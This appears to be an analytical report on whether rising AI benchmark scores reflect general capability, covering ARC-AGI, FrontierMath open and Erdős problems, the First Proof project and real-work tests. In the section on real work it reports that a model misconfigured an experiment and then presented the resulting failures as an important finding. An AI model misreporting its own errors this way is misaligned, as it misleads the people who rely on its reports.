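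In December 2024, before ARC-AGI-2 came out, Chollet expected that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a large computing budget. The new puzzles were much harder for models. Murphy and colleagues list 16% as the best score for a general model in September 2025. But a general model passed 50% about three months later. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that the remaining obstacle was mainly engineering, which fits the scores above 90% later that year.

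The Metaculus forecast of 91% for ARC-AGI-2 was also accurate, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%. This question was easier than most of the others, because the forecasters were predicting only months ahead and could already see scores rising.

### Whether the surprises came only from public tests

In 2021 and 2022, forecasters greatly underestimated progress on public benchmarks. In 2025, when more of the questions were hidden, their forecasts were about right or too high. A supporter of the contamination objection could argue that the surprises shrank because fewer questions had leaked.

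The early forecasting failures did involve public tests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament for which the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that models later did significantly better than the participants had expected on three public benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

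But whether a test was public doesn't explain how accurate the 2025 forecasts were. In AI Digest's survey, forecasts were 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low for Cybench, a set of tasks from past hacking competitions. Forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam were also too high. All three tests are public. Some of the largest underestimates since then have been for FrontierMath, which is mostly hidden.

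Forecasters had more likely learned from their earlier mistakes. One member of the expert panel justified a high forecast by citing the rise in MATH scores from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. Respondents to AI Digest's survey were also already unusually confident about AI, so they are a poor comparison for the forecasters of 2021.

### Training aimed at whichever test is famous

Training for specific tests could also explain fast progress, even without leaks. Once a test becomes famous, companies want a high score on it. They can buy or generate similar problems, train on them until the score is good, and move on when the next test appears. Scores on every famous test would then rise quickly, while abilities that no famous test measures would improve more slowly.

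Companies certainly do some of this. Epoch AI says that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. Models also differ in ways that could reflect their developers' priorities. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models do better on software engineering than their general level would predict, and worse on mathematics. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. It set a record in mathematics but scored lower than Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

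The slower rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam also fits this explanation, because it's harder to prepare for questions on more than 100 subjects than for one kind of puzzle.

However, the 2025 forecasts suggest that aiming at a test has a limited effect. Some people predicted a very high score on SWE-bench Verified because so many companies were working on it, but the actual score was lower. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* had also aimed too high, predicting 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. On Cybench, many forecasters thought companies would be reluctant to report progress, since a high score could suggest that a model was dangerous, yet scores beat the forecast by more there than on any other benchmark. Two benchmarks can't settle the matter, but if companies' attention were the main cause of progress,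 we would expect the opposite result.

A better test would be to give models new questions that nobody knew about when the models were finished. The low launch scores in the table can't serve as this test, because the organisers chose problems that existing models failed. The new questions would have to come from people who didn't know or care what models find hard, such as school examiners.

Even if scores rose largely because companies focused on these tests, that doesn't support the contamination objection, because a model's score can be accurate even if practice has made its skill narrow. The forecasters were predicting scores, so they should have allowed for companies trying to raise them.

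### What this implies about the earlier forecasts

The hidden-test results do not prove that scores on older benchmarks were free of contamination, because the models that passed the hidden tests are not the ones that surprised people in 2022 and 2023. Developers could have relied on leaked answers then and built models with real ability later.

How much the new results should change someone's mind depends on how likely they would be if the older progress had been mostly false. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that contamination was the main source of progress before late 2024. If it was, they would give a 20% chance that scores on hidden tests would later rise this fast. If it wasn't, they would give an 80% chance. By Bayes' rule, after seeing the rise they should believe in the contamination explanation with probability

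(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

Suppose the person thinks that reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, were a break from earlier models. Fast progress on hidden tests would then be likely even if the earlier gains had been false, so they might raise the 20% chance to 60%. The same calculation then gives 43%, so the new results have barely changed their view. The six tests also aren't six separate pieces of evidence, because mostly the same models passed all of them.

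The disagreement is therefore about whether progress before and after late 2024 had the same causes. Some causes were the same, since Google improved Minerva by training it on more mathematics and sampling many answers, and later developers used both methods on a much larger scale. But reasoning models also learned from rewards for correct answers, and nobody can work out from FrontierMath how much of a 2023 score came from ability rather than contamination.

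Google checked at the time and found no sign that leaked problems had produced Minerva's 50.3% on MATH. Even if contamination had added 8 points, about the largest gap on GSM1k, the real figure would have been about 42%, more than three times the 12.7% that forecasters on Hypermind had predicted.

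## Unsolved problems, and the step from test scores to general capability

ARC-AGI's puzzles, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam all have answer keys, which someone could in principle leak. An unsolved problem has no answer key, so an AI system that solves one can't have memorised the solution, though it may have learned from papers that contain part of it. Contamination is a very hard way to explain success on such problems. That success is also relevant to step 5, the claim that a high score on unseen questions shows that a model is capable in general.

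### Open problems that a program can check

Unsolved problems have no answer key, so testers need another way to recognise a right answer. FrontierMath: Open Problems contains only problems whose solutions a computer program can check. The pilot version had 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. The benchmark later grew to 50 problems.

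One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose Galois group, which describes the symmetries among its roots, is the group M₂₃. A computer can quickly check a candidate polynomial, but no known technique can find one, even with an enormous search. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. No program can check infinitely many cases, so the checker tries the model's method on large numbers for which nobody has a construction. Passing this test is strong evidence that the method works, but it isn't a proof.

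Each problem belongs to one of four categories: Moderately Interesting, Solid Result, Major Advance and Breakthrough. Epoch AI first tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, which could solve easier versions with known solutions but made little progress on the open problems. Sometimes they stopped after identifying a problem as open. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved none of the open problems when Epoch AI first tested it.

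In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem in the Moderately Interesting category, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. The problem was a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 but had not managed to prove. One reader compared the result to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's cues, because Barreto and Price might have steered the model with their prompts. But Epoch AI then ran the problem in its standard harness, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved it at least some of the time. In July David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, solved a problem about the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers, which was in the next category, Solid Result.

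Epoch AI doesn't give models a percentage score on this benchmark. It retires each problem once someone solves it, since later models could look up the solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that the checker could accept, so a model's failure on any one problem is weak evidence that it lacks ability.

As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only company that had bought access to the checking programs. This matters less than its access to the original FrontierMath, because a checking program doesn't contain the solution. OpenAI could use one to test thousands of candidate answers, but a correct answer to an open problem is still a discovery.

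### FrontierMath Erdős

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so a program has no polynomial or other object to check. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids this problem by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some famous and others soon forgotten. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them, and 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. He judged that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

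A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program checks that the model proved exactly the statement it received and didn't assume the result or tamper with the checker.

In the results published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, but these do not count towards the score. The table covers all of Astra's attempts at the five conjectures it solved at least once.

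| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The question is how small the largest number, N, can be in a set of n numbers. Powers of two give N = 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is half of 2ⁿ, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists, because for any ε > 0, however small, there are sets with

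N ≤ ε × 2ⁿ

With only 68 conjectures, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's 3% runs from about 0.4% to 10%, and two successes against none could be luck. But Astra really was better on problems 74 and 126. It solved them in all ten of its attempts, always for less than $300, while the other four models each tried both problems once and failed.

The same model had scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. The Erdős problems are harder, since nobody had solved them, and writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. The 3% therefore probably underestimates the share of these problems that Astra could solve on paper for the same money.

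Contamination can't have raised these scores in the usual way, because nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026. Solutions will now enter training data, but testers can exclude every problem solved before a later model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest.

### Solved problems that nobody has published

The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published. Each problem is therefore known to have a solution, which is not guaranteed for the problems in either of Epoch AI's open-problem sets. The project also resembles the freshly written exam that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in 2023 to protect against contamination.

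Experts mark the answers by hand. For the second batch of ten problems, thirty referees reviewed 39 answers from four AI systems without knowing which system had written them. They rated each answer as flawless, publishable with minor or major revisions, or rejected, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. Howlett (2026) reported in June, in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, that the best model got six or seven right.

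The third batch followed in October. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and the organisers knew that every problem had a solution of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Both had improved by two problems since June. Every problem was solved by at least one system, though a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none.

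These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that leading models can only repeat published answers. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of problems. Astra solved 70% of research problems that had fairly short proofs and 3% of open problems that a specialist chose for their difficulty, so neither figure is its success rate on mathematical research as a whole.

### Tao's complaints about announced solutions

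Companies have announced many more AI solutions to unsolved problems than these tests contain. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that most of this evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Companies announce successes but not failures, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Companies also often don't disclose how many attempts the model made or how much computing it used. Mathematicians may have guided the model, and it is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

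FrontierMath Erdős addresses the complaints about failures, costs and human help by setting the problems, budget and harness in advance. The problems are open, so they have no published solutions, but a model can still build on earlier papers.

OpenAI answered some of the complaints in October 2026, when it published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000, so its success rate was about 9%. For full solutions, which OpenAI put at 63% of the 372 (about 234 problems), the rate was about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%, presumably on a different selection of problems. Someone who saw only the 372 results could easily have imagined a rate closer to 45% than to 6%.

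The average result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from one prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much help the other prompts contained. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, but 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean.

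People can also help after a model has found a solution. OpenAI announced ten results in August, and Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. This help affects how well a paper reads more than who solved the problem.

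### The 2011 preprint

Tao's complaint about earlier literature is the hardest to settle. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that starts with a model reproducing a solution from its training data. Further along, the model combines known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem, apparently by taking a shortcut through a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know. This case falls somewhere in between. The model got full marks for an easier calculation than the one the author wanted to test.

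The score overstated how much original reasoning the model had done, although the shortcut wasn't contamination and Epoch AI's rules allow it. For its open problems, Epoch AI decided in advance that a solution would be much weaker evidence of progress if an overlooked paper already contained most of it. This caveat would not apply if the model had adapted known results in a new way.

How much credit GPT-5.4 Pro deserves therefore depends on how much of the solution was already in the preprint. One could test this by giving the preprint to an older model that had failed on the problem. If the older model then succeeded, the preprint probably contained most of the solution. If it still failed, GPT-5.4 Pro must have contributed more than a good search.

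In either case the model had an ability it could use again. A memorised exam answer doesn't help with other questions, but a model that finds a useful paper a specialist missed may do the same on other problems. The example is therefore weak evidence of original reasoning but stronger evidence that the model can help with research.

### Famous problems solved in 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and had conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Many mathematicians had published partial results on the problem. Bloom had criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark, because AI had often solved obscure ones with small changes to known techniques. He regards this solution and two others as a watershed.

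In July Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The Jacobian determinant of a function built from polynomials measures how much the function stretches space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo the function. A counterexample is easy to check once found. One calculates the determinant and shows that the function sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it.

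*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which limits how irregularly the primes can be spaced.

These results provide evidence that no benchmark score can. Mathematicians considered the problems important long before anyone could test an AI system on them, so nobody chose them to make models look good or bad. People had also tried to solve them for decades, so it is very unlikely that the training data contained a complete solution that nobody had noticed. A proof is also useful in itself, whereas a correct answer to a FrontierMath question only reproduces what its author already knew.

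A few famous proofs aren't enough to measure how often models succeed, which is why Epoch AI wants a fixed set of problems as a "denominator". They also don't show where the ideas came from. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* described even the most impressive AI results up to then as applications of known techniques, and said that inventing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant further step.

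### The case that the tests are narrow

One reason to doubt step 5 is that the hidden tests all contain tasks with clear goals and checkable answers. Companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so models may be unusually good at them. Epoch AI itself warns that AI may be especially well suited to open problems whose solutions a program can check.

Even within mathematics, these tests leave out a lot of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find good ones. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it "often much more difficult" to discover the right lemmas, or intermediate results, than to prove them. First Proof's referees also found weaknesses in citations and exposition. Only four of Astra's ten answers in October had adequate citations, and a third of the answers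 from ProofCouncil, the top system, received negative average marks for exposition.

ARC Prize rejects step 5 for its own games. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said the score was not proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test.

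Astra's results elsewhere were uneven. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra scored 166 overall at its launch, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering.

When Astra didn't answer a factual question correctly, it also often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured this hallucination rate at 51%. That was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 92%, but surprisingly high for a model that could disprove a 95-year-old conjecture.

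*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on a set of 206 professional tasks in fields from law to chip design but was similarly bad at software engineering.

### The case for a broad ability

Supporters of step 5 reply that one model did well on tests that have little in common. OpenAI reported top scores for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath's research problems, ARC-AGI-3's games and ExploitBench's software flaws, and the model went on to solve Erdős problems. A general improvement in reasoning is a simpler explanation for these results than a different trick for each test.

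The way Astra played ARC-AGI-3 also supports this view. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a small set of logical rules and invented an algebraic shorthand to track objects and plan its moves. Once leading models worked out how a game behaved, they usually played it about as efficiently as a human, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. Describing a new situation with symbols and then reasoning about them would also be useful in mathematics and programming.

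The gaps between scores are also small compared with the pace of progress. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Astra's 3-point deficit to Fable 5.1 in software engineering equals less than three months of progress, and the 6-point gap between its own mathematics and software scores equals about five months. This assumes that each field progresses at the same rate as the overall index, which may not be exactly true. Still, a model that is a few months behind in its weaker field is not narrow in the way a chess program is.

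Good scores in several fields don't prove that one ability produced them, because companies can train the same model separately for each field. Most of the evidence for a broad ability also comes from tasks with a definite goal and a way to check the result. This evidence suggests that leading models have a real skill at well-defined problems and can use it in many subjects, including on unsolved problems. Finding out whether the skill extends to poorly defined tasks would require different evidence.

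*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". The description fits both sides' evidence fairly well, but the dispute is largely about how much the unevenness matters.

### How top models do at real work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research, and marked the results against the standards it uses for employees. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). On every task, Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

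The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming, than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. It can prove difficult theorems, but it made a mistake here that a careful junior researcher would probably notice.

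In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index. None met the standard for employees.

A strict standard for finished work can hide a lot of ability. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the model has the same chance, p, of meeting each one independently. Its chance of producing acceptable work is

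p²⁰

If p is 65%, this is about 0.02%. At 95% it is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but the calculation shows why a model can meet most of them and still almost never finish a job properly, and why a fairly small improvement when p is already high could suddenly make a model much more useful. Epoch AI removed one basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that work.

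The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis, and people compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the improvement came from better harnesses. Progress on real work has therefore been fast too, but it started from a much lower level than progress on the hidden tests.

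The evidence for step 5 is good if "capable in general" means that a model can solve new, well-defined problems in many fields, but the step is too strong if the phrase means that a model can reliably do a skilled person's job. Contamination doesn't explain why models do worse at real work than on tests, because they also do well on hidden tests and have solved problems that had no known answer. The more likely reasons are that jobs include many tasks with unclear goals, and that one serious mistake can spoil otherwise good work.
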